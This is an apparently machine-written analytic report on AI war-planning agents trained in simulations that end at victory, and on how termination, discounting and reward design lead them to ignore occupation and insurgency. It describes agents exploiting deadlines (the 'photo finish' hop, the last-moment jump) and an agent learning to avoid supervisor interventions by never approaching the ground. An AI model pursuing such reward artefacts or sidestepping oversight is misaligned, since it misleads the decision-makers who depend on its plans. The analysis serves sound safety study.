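# AI strategists trained in simulated wars that end at victory: what happens to occupation, settlement and peace

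## The claim and the argument behind it

An AI strategist is an AI system that proposes or chooses campaign plans, rather than steering a single weapon or vehicle. One way to build such a system is to have it fight many simulated wars and reward it when it does well. A simulated war commonly ends when one side has won or time has run out. Real wars have consequences long after that point, known here as the aftermath: a settlement or the lack of one, an occupation, perhaps an insurgency, reconstruction, and a change in how other states regard the winner. The claim is that a strategist trained on wars that stop at victory learns to disregard the aftermath, and so favours plans that win the war but leave a worse peace.

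Suppose Blue invades Red in a simulated campaign. The run ends as soon as Blue's troops hold Red's capital, the software adds the reward for a win, and the next run begins with both armies back at their starting lines. A small game in *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (2025) has a similar structure. A team wins by capturing the enemy base or eliminating every enemy agent. The winner gains 250 points and the loser loses 250. In a version with shooting, hitting an opponent earns 400 points, more than winning does.

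A government whose army had taken a real capital would have to work out who would police the streets and restore the water supply, whether anyone on the losing side still had the authority to sign a surrender, and whether the remaining troops would obey it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Military Contribution to Stabilization* says that conventional opponents may reappear even after their defeat, or irregular forces may reinforce them, and that soldiers may have to help restore public order, the rule of law and basic services. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.05 Stabilization* (2018) told planners to consider how troops would move from fighting a threat to working among a population, and how combat and the choice of local partners affect politics in the country. The way Blue took the city would therefore already have affected the politics it faced after the victory.

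### How a simulated war teaches

Reinforcement learning is a method by which a system learns from trial, error and reward. Black and Darken (2024), in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, set out the standard vocabulary for a military readership. The decision-maker is the agent, and the world in which it acts is the environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is simply a number, and finds itself in a new state. Its policy is the rule that gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each possible action. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards:

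$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Here *T* is the last step. An episode is one run from a starting state to step *T*. A reset then returns the simulated world to a starting state.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used programming interface for the simulated environments in which agents are trained. Atlatl, the simple combat simulation that Black and Darken use, runs on it. Only one function, called step, carries out the agent's action and moves the simulated world forward. Once an episode has reached a final state, the program must reset the world before it can call step again. If the episode ends when the capital falls, the agent therefore has no experience of the morning after. It observes no state and takes no action then, and nothing from that morning is added to the sum of its rewards.

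Towers and colleagues illustrate the effect with a racing car. If the episode terminates at the end of the last lap, a car that was about to crash just beyond the finish line has lost nothing, because the crash will never happen. (Where a time limit merely cuts the episode off, the algorithm should instead estimate the rewards still to come, and the car then has a reason to finish under control.)

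### How wars end

War termination is the process by which fighting ends, through settlement, surrender, collapse or exhaustion. A military end state is the situation in which the armed forces have met their military objectives, such as capturing the capital and breaking the enemy army. A political end state is the situation the government went to war to reach. Doctrine writers do not always distinguish these terms. Germany entered a reservation to *AJP-3.2*, NATO's manual on land operations, saying that its use of "end state" was unclear. Germany holds that there is only one end state, and that the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing political body, sets it by stating the conditions for an acceptable conclusion to the alliance's involvement.

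Occupation is a legal condition that can begin at about the point where the simulated campaign stops. *Occupation and international humanitarian law*, a guide by lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), starts from Article 42 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which limits an occupation to territory where a hostile army has established its authority and can exercise it. *Military occupation*, an entry in the online RULAC database of armed conflicts, gives a three-part test: foreign forces are present without the consent of the effective local government, that government cannot exercise its authority because of them, and they impose their own. Troops who have taken a capital and driven out its government may well meet all three conditions on the same day. The Geneva Conventions then apply even if nobody resists. The occupier must ensure that the population's basic needs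 are met, and ICRC lawyers stress that its security powers are strictly limited. Internment and assigned residence are the most severe security measures it may take against protected persons.

Stabilization is the civilian and military work of reducing violence, restoring security and the rule of law, and supporting a political order that local people accept. It is broader than occupation and can happen without one. In the 2018 directive, the Department of Defense called it "an inherently political endeavor" and held that combat success cannot become a lasting strategic gain without it.

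### The five premises

The argument that training on simulated victories produces a short-sighted strategist needs all of the following.

1. Military simulations stop at a military result and reward it.
2. An agent trained on them gives no weight to what follows.
3. Ways of winning differ in their aftermath, and those that win most surely sometimes leave the worst one.
4. The indifference persists when the agent advises on a real war.
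5. Neither human direction nor the agent's other knowledge corrects it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Let a win score +1 and a loss −1. Plan A, which shells the capital into submission, wins 90 percent of the time, so its expected return is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Plan B, a slower encirclement with an offer of terms, wins 85 percent of the time, so its expected return is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. The agent learns to choose A. Suppose the government would subtract 0.5 for the aftermath of a win by A and 0.1 for the aftermath of a win by B (leaving aside what follows a defeat). Plan A is then worth 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35 and plan B is worth 0.7 − 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.615, so the government would prefer B. Under premises 1 and 2, the agent's return omits these deductions. Under premise 3, the deductions differ between the plans, and under premises 4 and 5, the agent's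 choice of A carries over to a real decision.

Premise 1 would be false if the simulators that train strategists continued past victory, or if they stopped there but scored the victory by the condition in which it left the country. Several published research simulators do neither. Atlatl scores kills, losses and the holding of urban areas. The reward in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) balances defeating the enemy and occupying urban hexagons against preserving one's own force. In *TABX* (2026), an episode ends when one team is incapacitated or the steps run out, and a tied score at the step limit counts as a loss for the allied team. But these are all small tactical tools, and none plans a campaign. Designers could also change the practice that the premise describes. Black and Darken remark that Atlatl's metrics can easily be changed, and the 2018 directive made an under secretary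 responsible for requiring that the department's models and simulations adequately address stabilization, though whether they ever did is a separate question.

Premise 2 fails to the extent that the reward includes something that happens to correlate with a good aftermath. Preserving one's own force is a plausible example, since an army with fewer losses has more soldiers to keep order afterward. Rewarding this gives the aftermath some weight unintentionally, but it can also make the aftermath worse, because heavy bombardment may be the easiest way to spare one's own infantry.

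Premise 3 is a claim about war, and its truth does not depend on AI. It would be false if the surest route to victory also left the best peace, because an agent indifferent to the peace could then do no damage. It would also be false if the aftermath depended almost entirely on what came after the campaign, such as money, diplomacy and the conduct of the occupiers. *Concluding Conflict*, an essay by the US Army strategist James Micciche, distinguishes excelling at warfare from succeeding at war, and its main illustration is Vietnam. Officials there turned policy into tasks such as killing more enemy troops and bombing particular targets, which generated plenty of data. The United States lost no major battle and still failed. Those tasks clearly resemble the scoring rules above, but the case shows only that success in battle is not enough. Premise 3 requires that different routes to the same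 victory leave different kinds of peace, which Vietnam cannot establish because the United States did not win there.

Premise 4 would be false if the agent's priorities changed once it left the simulator. It might also not matter, if the agent performed so badly on real problems that no staff would use it. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a framework for generating and judging tactical courses of action, is partly a response to the "sim-to-real" gap between simulated and real settings. An agent can also keep its skills in a new setting but pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. This problem, called goal misgeneralization, complicates the premise but does not necessarily refute it.

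Premise 5 looks the easiest to deny. Black and Darken want their agent to advise planners and do not foresee AI replacing human judgment. A careful staff could go further and consult it only on combat. Heath (2023), discussing wargames of a US–China conflict near Taiwan, warns analysts against repurposing combat games for political questions such as war termination, and the same caution would apply to a strategist trained on combat. But even a question that sounds purely military, such as "how do we take the city?", involves choosing between plan A and plan B. An adviser that ranks plans by their chance of success will put A first, and unless someone asks, the minister will not learn that B was available with a chance of success five percentage points lower.

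Human planners have also badly divided the work of fighting a war and handling its aftermath. Micciche quotes General Tommy Franks, who oversaw the 2003 invasion of Iraq, telling policymakers, "You pay attention to the day after, I'll pay attention to the day of." Micciche adds that during the second half of the war in Afghanistan, the executive and Congress both ignored countless reports by the government's own inspector general on how dire the situation was. People can correct an indifferent adviser, but only if they consider the aftermath themselves and have the authority to act on it.

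### Three meanings of myopia

The word "myopia" covers three different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The fault alleged in premise 2 is that the planner gives the future no weight. Such a planner would not give up even a tenth of a percentage point in its chance of winning to improve the aftermath, however large the improvement.

A planner may give the future too little weight. Many learning algorithms multiply each later reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With daily steps and a factor of 0.99, a reward a year away counts for about 2.5 percent of the same reward today. But a planner that gives the future too little weight may still give it enough to change plans. In the invented example, the agent would switch to plan B once it gave the aftermath a little over 27 percent of the weight the government gives it.

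Or a planner may care about the future but fail to predict it. According to Micciche, Russia expected a quick and decisive victory in Ukraine but ended up in a war that lasted years. Its planners could have made that mistake even if they cared about the harm a long war would do.

An agent can have more than one of these faults. In *AGAMOTTO*, a state could be a set of friendly and enemy positions. An agent that has only observed positions cannot foresee an insurgency, whatever its reward. Adding a civilian population to the simulator would give the agent information it could use to predict one, but if the reward stayed the same, the agent would have no more incentive to avoid it than before. Adding a reward for a quiet occupation, in a simulator that models occupations badly, would train the agent to pursue the wrong thing. To tell the faults apart, one can have a system predict what would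 follow each plan, then test separately whether changing those predictions changes the plan it picks.

An agent that is indifferent to the aftermath of a war has no wish to do harm. If two plans win equally often, the reward does not favor the one with the worse aftermath, and accidents of training will decide between them. The damage comes when sparing a bridge or a ministry would slightly lower the odds of victory, because the agent will never accept lower odds to spare it. Its plan could therefore be ruinous even though a search for hostile intent would find none.

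### Which systems the argument is about

The argument applies most directly to agents that learn by reinforcement inside a simulator and know little else. They have almost none of the "other knowledge" in premise 5, so everything depends on the reward, the simulator and the people in charge. Black and Darken hope a superhuman agent of this kind will eventually advise military decision-makers, though in 2024 they wrote that no AI agent had yet been shown to outperform humans generally in wargaming. Demand for military advisory software has grown since. According to *AGAMOTTO*, the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has accelerated its programs to put AI into decision support, in good part because of White House guidance.

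A language model used as a planner learns mainly by predicting text, including histories of occupations, failed settlements and insurgencies. Its training did not stop at the fall of a simulated capital, so premises 1 and 2 do not describe it as it stands. Its plans could still be short-sighted for other reasons. Developers might train it further on a combat simulator's score. Its instructions might set a last turn and so imply that nothing afterward counts. Or a staff might ask it for fifty plans, run them all through a combat simulator and keep the one that wins most often. In that case, the model may be able to predict what plan A would do to the country, but the selection does not use that prediction.

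## What an agent learns from how an episode ends

Premise 2 holds that an agent trained on simulated wars gives no weight to what follows them. Nobody has to program this indifference deliberately, because it follows from a convention about what value a learning algorithm should assign to the future once an episode ends. The convention is right for most tasks, which is partly why it is easy to overlook in a task where it does harm.

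### The number after the last step

The return in the opening example was a plain sum of rewards. Most algorithms use a discounted sum, which Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the agent's action at step *t*, and γ is the discount factor. All rewards count in full when γ = 1, but at γ = 0.9 a reward that comes ten steps later counts about 35 percent as much.

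Halfway through a campaign, most of this sum still lies ahead. The agent therefore learns an estimate, *V(s)*, of the return it can expect from state *s* onward, and revises the estimate after every step. Suppose an action earns a reward *r* and leads to a new state *s′*. The algorithm moves *V(s)* toward a learning target *y*:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminates at } s' \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

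An agent bootstraps when it uses *V(s′)*, its own estimate of future reward, in place of rewards it has not yet observed. At termination, the algorithm does not bootstrap. Programmers usually handle both cases in one expression, multiplying *V(s′)* by a factor that is 0 at a terminal state and 1 everywhere else. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), leaving out this factor is the most common one-line mistake in computing returns, and it makes the agent learn "fake continuation values" for a future that does not exist. The textbook's short test for this mistake checks that the target at every terminal step equals the immediate reward. A war simulator that terminates at victory passes the test only if the aftermath adds nothing to that target.

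Pardo and colleagues treat an ended episode as if the agent had entered an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives no reward. The value of such a state must satisfy *V* = 0 + γ*V*, and for any γ below 1 the only solution is *V* = 0. The terminal value, meaning the worth assigned to the state in which an episode ends, is therefore zero whether the captured capital is in ruins or still has running waterworks. If victory gives a reward of +1, the target for the winning move is +1 in both cases. If there are no other rewards, the target is γ one move earlier, γ² two moves earlier, and so on back to the opening. The agent therefore has no reason at any point in the campaign to prefer the intact city. Designers could change this by making the +1 depend on the condition of the city, which is one of the remedies discussed later.

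Some algorithms do not bootstrap. REINFORCE, one of the oldest, updates the agent after the episode ends, using the sum of the rewards it received. That sum also stops at the last step, so premise 2 does not depend on the choice of algorithm.

What an agent learns about occupation does depend on where the episode ends. Suppose a campaign passes through six towns on the way to the capital, and the simulator includes partisans who cut supply lines. An agent could learn to treat the early towns gently, because trouble there would make it lose battles later. It would not learn to treat the capital the same way, because the episode ends there. Premise 2 is therefore too strong for simulators with long campaigns and some model of the population, since their agents give weight to an occupation for as long as it can still affect who wins.

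### What a deadline teaches

An episode can also stop at a time limit while the war is still going on. Towers and colleagues call an ending a termination if it depends on the state the agent has reached, and a truncation if it depends only on elapsed time. OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of their software, did not clearly separate the two. The algorithm should keep bootstrapping after a truncation, which *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as standard practice. The racing car that may crash just past the finish line collects less reward during the race if it finishes more safely.

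Pardo and colleagues built several small tasks to show the effects of handling time limits in different ways. In one, the Last Moment problem, the agent starts in state A and can either stay there for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave state B, and every further step there brings a penalty of 1. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, so an agent that can observe the remaining time learns to wait until the final step and then jump. This is optimal within the task because the episode ends before any penalty arrives. Without the deadline, the same jump would earn 1 and then incur penalties with a discounted total of 99, at γ = 0.99.

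"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" uses a two-goal gridworld to show that identical rewards can produce three different behaviors. An agent starts on a random square of a small board. It gets 50 points for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching the opposite corner. It loses 1 point for each move and none for staying put, and the episode ends after three steps or when it reaches either corner. An agent that knows how much time is left goes to the nearest corner if it can arrive in time and otherwise stays where it is. An agent that treats the time limit as a termination but cannot observe the clock always heads for the nearest corner, even when it has no time to get there. An agent that bootstraps at the time limit learns to head for the 50-point corner from anywhere on the board, although none of its training episodes lasted more than three steps.

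In a third task, which concerns risk, a car sits in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking works 80 percent of the time but carries a 10 percent chance of a collision that ends the episode. The agent that could observe the clock adjusted how often it overtook to the time and distance remaining. More generally, Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent with a fixed deadline may take greater risks as the deadline approaches, because its objective covers nothing after that point. In a wargame with a fixed last turn, the equivalent would be a final assault that captures ground for points but leaves the army unable to hold it.

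The best-known result comes from a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When episodes lasted 300 steps and the robot could observe the time remaining, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. When they bootstrapped at the time limit instead, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time, from training episodes of only 200 steps (their detailed account of the experiment gives 300). In another task, a ball pushed a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough for one target, and the bootstrapping agent did far better than the standard one in tests of 1,000 steps.

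*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) found the same benefit with a different learning algorithm and physics simulator. The gains were greatest for the simulated bodies that most often survived to the time limit, as would be expected if the treatment of the limit caused them.

These experiments support a fairly strong form of premise 2. The robot that fell over had the physical skill to stay upright, and changing how the algorithm treated the last step changed what the robot did. But the experiments covered only hopping, pushing and walking. Encouragingly, short episodes did not prevent good long-run behavior once the algorithm handled the cut-off correctly.

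### Why relabelling victory as a cut-off does not suffice

An engineer could record the fall of the capital as a truncation by changing one flag. The target for the winning move would then be 1 + γV(s′), where s′ is the state just after the city's capture and V(s′) is the estimated value of the aftermath.

The difficulty is getting a reliable estimate of *V(s′)*. Pardo and colleagues say that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and that an agent usually gets these by exploring enough of the possible states. The hopping robot does this easily, because its posture at step 300 resembles postures it passed through at step 100, and it has experienced what followed those. In the gridworld, every square except the corners served as the start of some episode, so the algorithm could join three-step fragments into longer routes. But an agent whose every run stops when the capital falls has never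 acted in an occupied city. This extension of their result to war is an inference from how bootstrapping works, which their experiments don't test.

With the changed flag, an agent that keeps its values in a table would never update the entry for the captured city, because no recorded step begins there. If that entry started at zero, as is common, the target would still be 1 + γ × 0 = 1. A neural network would give the captured city some value by extrapolation, most likely from the position just before the victory. If it cannot tell the two positions apart and gives both the value *V*, training pushes *V* toward 1 + γ*V*. At γ = 0.99, *V* settles at 100, as though the army could keep capturing the same capital forever, and like the table's 0, this value has nothing to do with the waterworks.

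Zehnder (2026) warns in *rl-triton*, a library for computing these targets quickly, that after a truncated step the next value in memory belongs to the following episode and cannot stand for what would have come next. The user must supply the right value, which for the robot can be the agent's own estimate. For the captured capital, somebody would have to know what the occupation is worth. A programmer who ignored the warning would value the conquest as if it led straight to the first day of another war, with both armies restored.

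The simple fix might still work if agents generalize to situations they have not met, but the evidence that neural networks do this is mixed. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) studies a simple class of control problems that permits exact proofs. A controller trained without enough exploration did not extrapolate to starting states absent from training, but one trained with enough exploration did so partly or perfectly. Reda and colleagues trained simulated walkers from nearly identical starting poses and then tested them from widely varied ones. A two-legged walker scored about 10, compared with 585 for one trained on the varied poses, but a simulated cheetah did slightly better after narrow training than after broad training. Those tests measured what the agents did, not how well they estimated future reward. An unfamiliar pose is also a much smaller change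 than going from fighting an army to governing a city.

Even a perfect forecast of the occupation would not be enough, because the simulator has no reward for it. If every month after the victory has zero reward, the correct value of the captured city is zero and relabelling changes nothing. Some simulators reward holding urban ground at each step. Bootstrapping would extend that reward past the victory, and the agent would learn to value an occupation for the ground it held, however badly it treated the inhabitants. A designer therefore needs to add both experience of the aftermath and a judgment about which aftermaths are better. Pardo and colleagues suggest varying the starting states so that the agent explores more widely, and a designer could start some runs on the day after the capital falls. If the simulator can represent an occupation, those runs would supply the experience, but the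 designer would still have to decide which aftermaths to reward.

A recent experiment with racing cars shows that the wrong kind of continuation can be worse than none. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, trained a one-tenth-scale car that could recover from most crashes. After a collision an automatic controller backed it away from the wall, and driving resumed within seconds. They compared three ways of handling the crash:

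- Termination, the conventional treatment, drops all the driving that would have followed. It adds a penalty for crashing that nobody wrote into the reward.
- The time-out treatment continues from the state after recovery, but discounts the recovery as if it took a single step.
- Their own method continues from the same state and discounts it by the time the recovery actually took.

On a simulated copy of Honda and colleagues' laboratory track, average returns were about 53 with termination, 11 with the time-out and 140 with their own method. The cars crashed in 70, 100 and 3 percent of test runs respectively. The researchers say the time-out did poorly because recovery carried no penalty beyond the explicit one for crashing, so the car drove too aggressively.

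Those numbers don't isolate the effect of counting the recovery time correctly, because the method also includes an adjustment that stabilizes the rewards. Without that adjustment, counting the recovery time correctly still beat the time-out on all three simulated tracks, but it did not beat termination on any of them, and results varied widely between runs. With another learning algorithm, the full method did worse than termination on one of the three tracks. The evidence that a careless continuation does damage is therefore stronger than the evidence that this method fixes the problem.

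In a simulated war, it would be careless to continue from the captured city without counting the time and money needed to get it governed. Ending an episode at a crash makes the crash look worse than it is, because it leaves out the good driving that would have followed. Ending at a victory has the opposite effect if an insurgency would have followed, making the victory look better than it is.

### Two plans for the same capital

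The example of plans A and B, in which all the numbers are invented, can now include time. As before, a victory is worth +1 and a defeat −1. Plan A has a 0.90 chance of winning and plan B has a 0.85 chance, so A leads by 0.80 to 0.70 when scored at victory. Both campaigns last equally long, so discounting before the end of the war affects them equally. An insurgency follows 60 percent of A's victories and 20 percent of B's.

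Now let an insurgency cost *L*. Plan A leads to one with probability 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, and plan B with probability 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. The plans are then worth

$$A = 0.80 - 0.54L, \qquad B = 0.70 - 0.17L$$

Plan B is better once 0.37*L* exceeds 0.10, or once *L* exceeds about 0.27. A government should therefore prefer B if it thinks the harm from an insurgency would be more than a little over a quarter of the gain from victory. The size of *L* makes no difference to an agent whose episodes end at victory.

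Insurgencies last for years, and the agent may discount those years. Set *L* = 1 and spread it evenly over the 96 months that follow the victory, beginning at once. With a monthly discount factor γ, the share of *L* that enters the agent's return, measured from the day of victory, is

$$\frac{1}{96}\left(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{95}\right) = \frac{1}{96}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{96}}{1-\gamma}$$

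The table shows the results of scoring the same two plans in several ways. Every row except the one for scoring at victory assumes that the simulator runs for the full 96 months.

| How the plans are scored | Share of *L* counted | Plan A | Plan B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At victory | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| All 96 months, no discounting | 1 | 0.26 | 0.53 | B |
| Monthly steps, γ = 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.59 | B |
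| Monthly steps, γ = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.68 | A |
| Hourly steps, γ = 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |

A longer episode does not fix the problem if the agent discounts future rewards steeply. At a monthly discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the agent still picks plan A, which more often ends in insurgency, even though the simulation includes eight years of occupation. It switches to plan B when γ reaches about 0.962.

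The length of the extension also matters. Even without discounting, a simulator that stopped one year after the victory would count only an eighth of *L*, and A would still score higher. The simulator would have to run for 26 months after the victory to reverse the choice.

Spreading the damage evenly over time is a simplifying assumption, and different timing could change the agent's choice. At a monthly γ of 0.97, the agent counts about 0.33 of the damage and chooses B. If the trouble began a year later, the share would fall to about 0.23 and the agent would choose A. A discounting agent therefore gives less weight to an insurgency that starts late than to one that starts immediately, even if both do the same damage.

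### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

Practitioners summarize a discount factor by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), the number of steps over which rewards still count for much. A factor of 0.9 gives ten steps and 0.99 gives a hundred. Because the horizon is measured in steps, the same γ can mean very different lengths of time. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) gives the example of a portfolio. With daily decisions and γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 trading days. With weekly decisions and γ = 0.95, it is 20 weeks, which is also 100 trading days. Honda and colleagues also used 0.99, but their car made 20 decisions a second, so its horizon was five seconds.

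Combat simulators may well advance by the hour or faster. At hourly steps, γ = 0.99 gives the agent an effective horizon of about four days. A loss that arrives a month after the victory counts for less than a tenth of a percent of its size, and the eight-year insurgency in the example counts for about 0.0014 of *L*. The loss from the insurgency would have to be nearly 190 times the gain from victory before the agent switched to B. To give the aftermath the same weight as a monthly factor of 0.99 does, the designers would need an hourly factor of about 0.999986.

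Designers are unlikely to choose a discount factor (γ) high enough to give weight to the insurgency by accident. A sixty-day campaign contains 1,440 hourly steps, and at γ = 0.99 a one-point victory on the last day is worth about half a millionth of a point on the first. The agent could hardly learn to win, so its designers would either add rewards along the way or raise γ. They might raise it to about 0.9993, which gives a horizon as long as the campaign. If the agent then won, they would have no reason to raise γ further, even though it would still count only about 2 percent of the insurgency.

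*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives some evidence that the best horizon for a task depends on where its rewards lie. The agents moved around a grid collecting rewards. They did best with a horizon of about 16 steps when the rewards lay close together, and about 32 when the rewards were more scattered. With a single large goal to reach, they did best with horizons between 32 and 512 steps, and with a large reward that disappeared after a time limit, they did best at 128. Engineers who tune γ by the score will therefore tend to find the horizon that suits the simulator. If the simulator rewards only victory, tuning will not reveal that this horizon is too short for a government.

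Two of their toy problems show what goes wrong. In one, an agent can take a reward of 10 at once or travel four steps further for 200. At γ = 0.4 the distant reward counts for about 5 and the agent takes the 10. At γ = 0.5 it counts for 12.5 and the agent goes after it. The other problem is closer to a costly victory. One branch pays 10 immediately. The other pays nothing, then 50, then −50. Its discounted worth is

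$$50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$$

Without discounting, gaining 50 and then losing it is worth zero, so the agent sensibly takes the 10. With γ between about 0.28 and 0.72, the agent goes for the 50 and loses it one step later, because the loss is discounted more than the gain. If the episode ended after the 50, that branch would be worth 50γ, and every agent with γ above 0.2 would take it, including one that did not discount at all. An undiscounted agent that ignores the loss must therefore have been trained without it, and adjusting γ cannot restore the loss.

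The effects of discounting can set in quite suddenly. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an ordinary planner with one that also gives credit for information gained. In tasks that required several observations before acting, the two behaved identically at a discount factor of γ = 0.9, because the benefit of later observations lay beyond the horizon. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking planner's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on a choice among uncertain payoffs. An adviser that stops gathering information because the benefit comes too late could do harm in an occupation, although these small, abstract problems are not direct evidence about war.

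Short horizons do not always produce short-sighted behavior. The robot that hopped for two hours trained with γ = 0.99, which at its rate of movement gave it a horizon of less than a second. It kept hopping because a posture that keeps it moving for the next second also prepares it for the second after. In some respects an occupation might work the same way. If shelling a district caused riots the next morning, an agent with even a fairly short horizon would take the riots into account, provided the simulation was still running. A short horizon is a problem when a choice looks good at first, such as one that makes the enemy army collapse quickly but leaves thousands of armed men without pay.

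A designer who wants the long-run answer can in principle get it by raising γ. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, for a finite set of policies, that there is a threshold below 1 above which the set of best policies no longer changes. In the two-plan example, with all 96 months simulated, that threshold is the monthly 0.962. But a higher factor demands much longer runs. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) deals with artificial time limits by extending episodes until the discounted rewards beyond the end become negligible. If no reward exceeds $r_{max}$, what lies beyond *n* extra steps can amount to at most

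$$r_{max}\,\frac{\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}$$

If a cost stays the same every month and never ends, simulating 29 extra months captures more than 95 percent of its discounted total at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, this takes 299 extra months. The steeper discount makes the extra simulation about ten times shorter only because it gives almost no weight to anything after the third year.

### When two plans win equally often

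If plan B in the example also won with probability 0.90, any government would choose it because it would still lead to fewer insurgencies. But if episodes were scored at victory, both plans would be worth exactly 0.80. The agent's choice would then depend on accidents of training, such as the random numbers that initialized its network or which plan happened to succeed more often in the first few hundred runs.

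*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies ties of this kind in machines that learn to avoid being stopped by a human supervisor. In one task, the supervisor stopped a simulated lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The lander could fully satisfy the objective either by landing gently or by never approaching the ground, and an agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground. The paper shows that other parts of the training set-up determine which of the equally good policies the agent learns. Its proposed method keeps the agent close to an earlier policy that already contains some useful knowledge of the task, and an agent trained this way completed the landing. Likewise, a military agent that started from a policy copied from careful human planners might keep some of their restraint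 wherever restraint did not reduce its reward in the simulator, while one that started from random play would have no such restraint to keep.

Designers sometimes choose how an agent breaks ties. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Near the end of a game, passing and playing on can lead to identical scores, so Wu added a tiny bias toward passing, which slightly sped up the finish. A tiny bias is enough because there is no competing reward to overcome. Likewise, if plans A and B won equally often, even a very small deduction for an insurgency would determine which one the agent chose. The same deduction would not change the agent's choice in the original example, where A wins more often.

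Discounting can also decide between policies that succeed equally often. *Learning to Reason Efficiently* shows that a discount factor close enough to 1 selects whichever of them finishes soonest. This is useful in the paper's setting, where a model should reach a correct answer without needless steps. In a war simulator, it would favor the quicker of two equally reliable campaigns. The quicker campaign could leave a better or worse peace, since a short war may spare a city or may depend on flattening it.

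Exact ties are probably rare, but near ties have much the same effect, because the agent learns from a limited number of noisy runs. If plan A wins 90 percent of the time and plan B 89.5 percent, telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 30,000 runs of each. With fewer runs, the agent could easily settle on either one by chance. A staff could check for this by training several copies of the agent from different random starts. If the copies disagree about how to take the city but win about equally often, their recommendations on that point reflect chance in training, and the staff can choose on other grounds with almost no effect on the odds of winning.

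## Where simulated wars stop and what they reward

Premise 1 holds that military simulations stop at a military result and reward it. The table compares the rules of five environments in which researchers have trained agents to fight. This report has not yet described two of them. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) simulates air combat "beyond visual range", in which jets fire guided missiles at opponents too far away to see. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to play MicroRTS, a simple strategy game about gathering resources, building barracks and producing troops. The team includes researchers from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the Dutch military faculty at Breda.

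| Environment | Forces | What ends an episode | Reward at the end | Reward along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TABX* | Two small teams of invented units | Elimination of a team, or a step limit | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Change in the gap between the teams' health |
| Sun and Tan | 1 to 10 jets a side | A decided engagement, the loss of every trained aircraft, or a time limit the user sets | Win or loss, with an adjustable weight | Position, speed, missile use, evasion, survival |
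| Leenders and colleagues | Workers and troops on a 16 × 16 map | A win or loss, or 2,000 steps | +10 for a win, −10 for a loss, 0 at the step limit | 0.6 per attack order, 0.5 per order for new troops, less for harvesting and building |
| *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* | 6 or 9 units a side | 40 phases (one side's turn each) | 25-point bonus | Control of cities, damage dealt and suffered |
| *AGAMOTTO* | Two squads of about 10 soldiers | Destruction of a squad, or 5,000 steps | +5 for a win, −5 for a loss, 0 at the step limit | +0.45 per enemy killed, −0.50 per soldier lost, tiny amounts for approaching the enemy |

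None of the five rewards anything to do with civilians, a government or a settlement, so in that respect they fit the premise well. But they reward different things, and some of those differences would matter if anyone built a strategist in a similar way.

### What the agents learn to value

In *TABX*, the team receives a small reward at each step, equal to the change in the gap between its own average health and the enemy's. Both teams start at full health, so without discounting these rewards add up to the final gap, and the whole episode is worth

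$$G = (H_{own} - H_{enemy}) \pm 1$$

Here *H* is the average share of health a team has left, and the last term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A team that wipes out its opponents and keeps 80 percent of its own health earns 1.8, while one that wins with 10 percent left earns 1.1. The agent therefore has an incentive to keep its own fighters healthy while winning, but no such incentive to protect anyone else.

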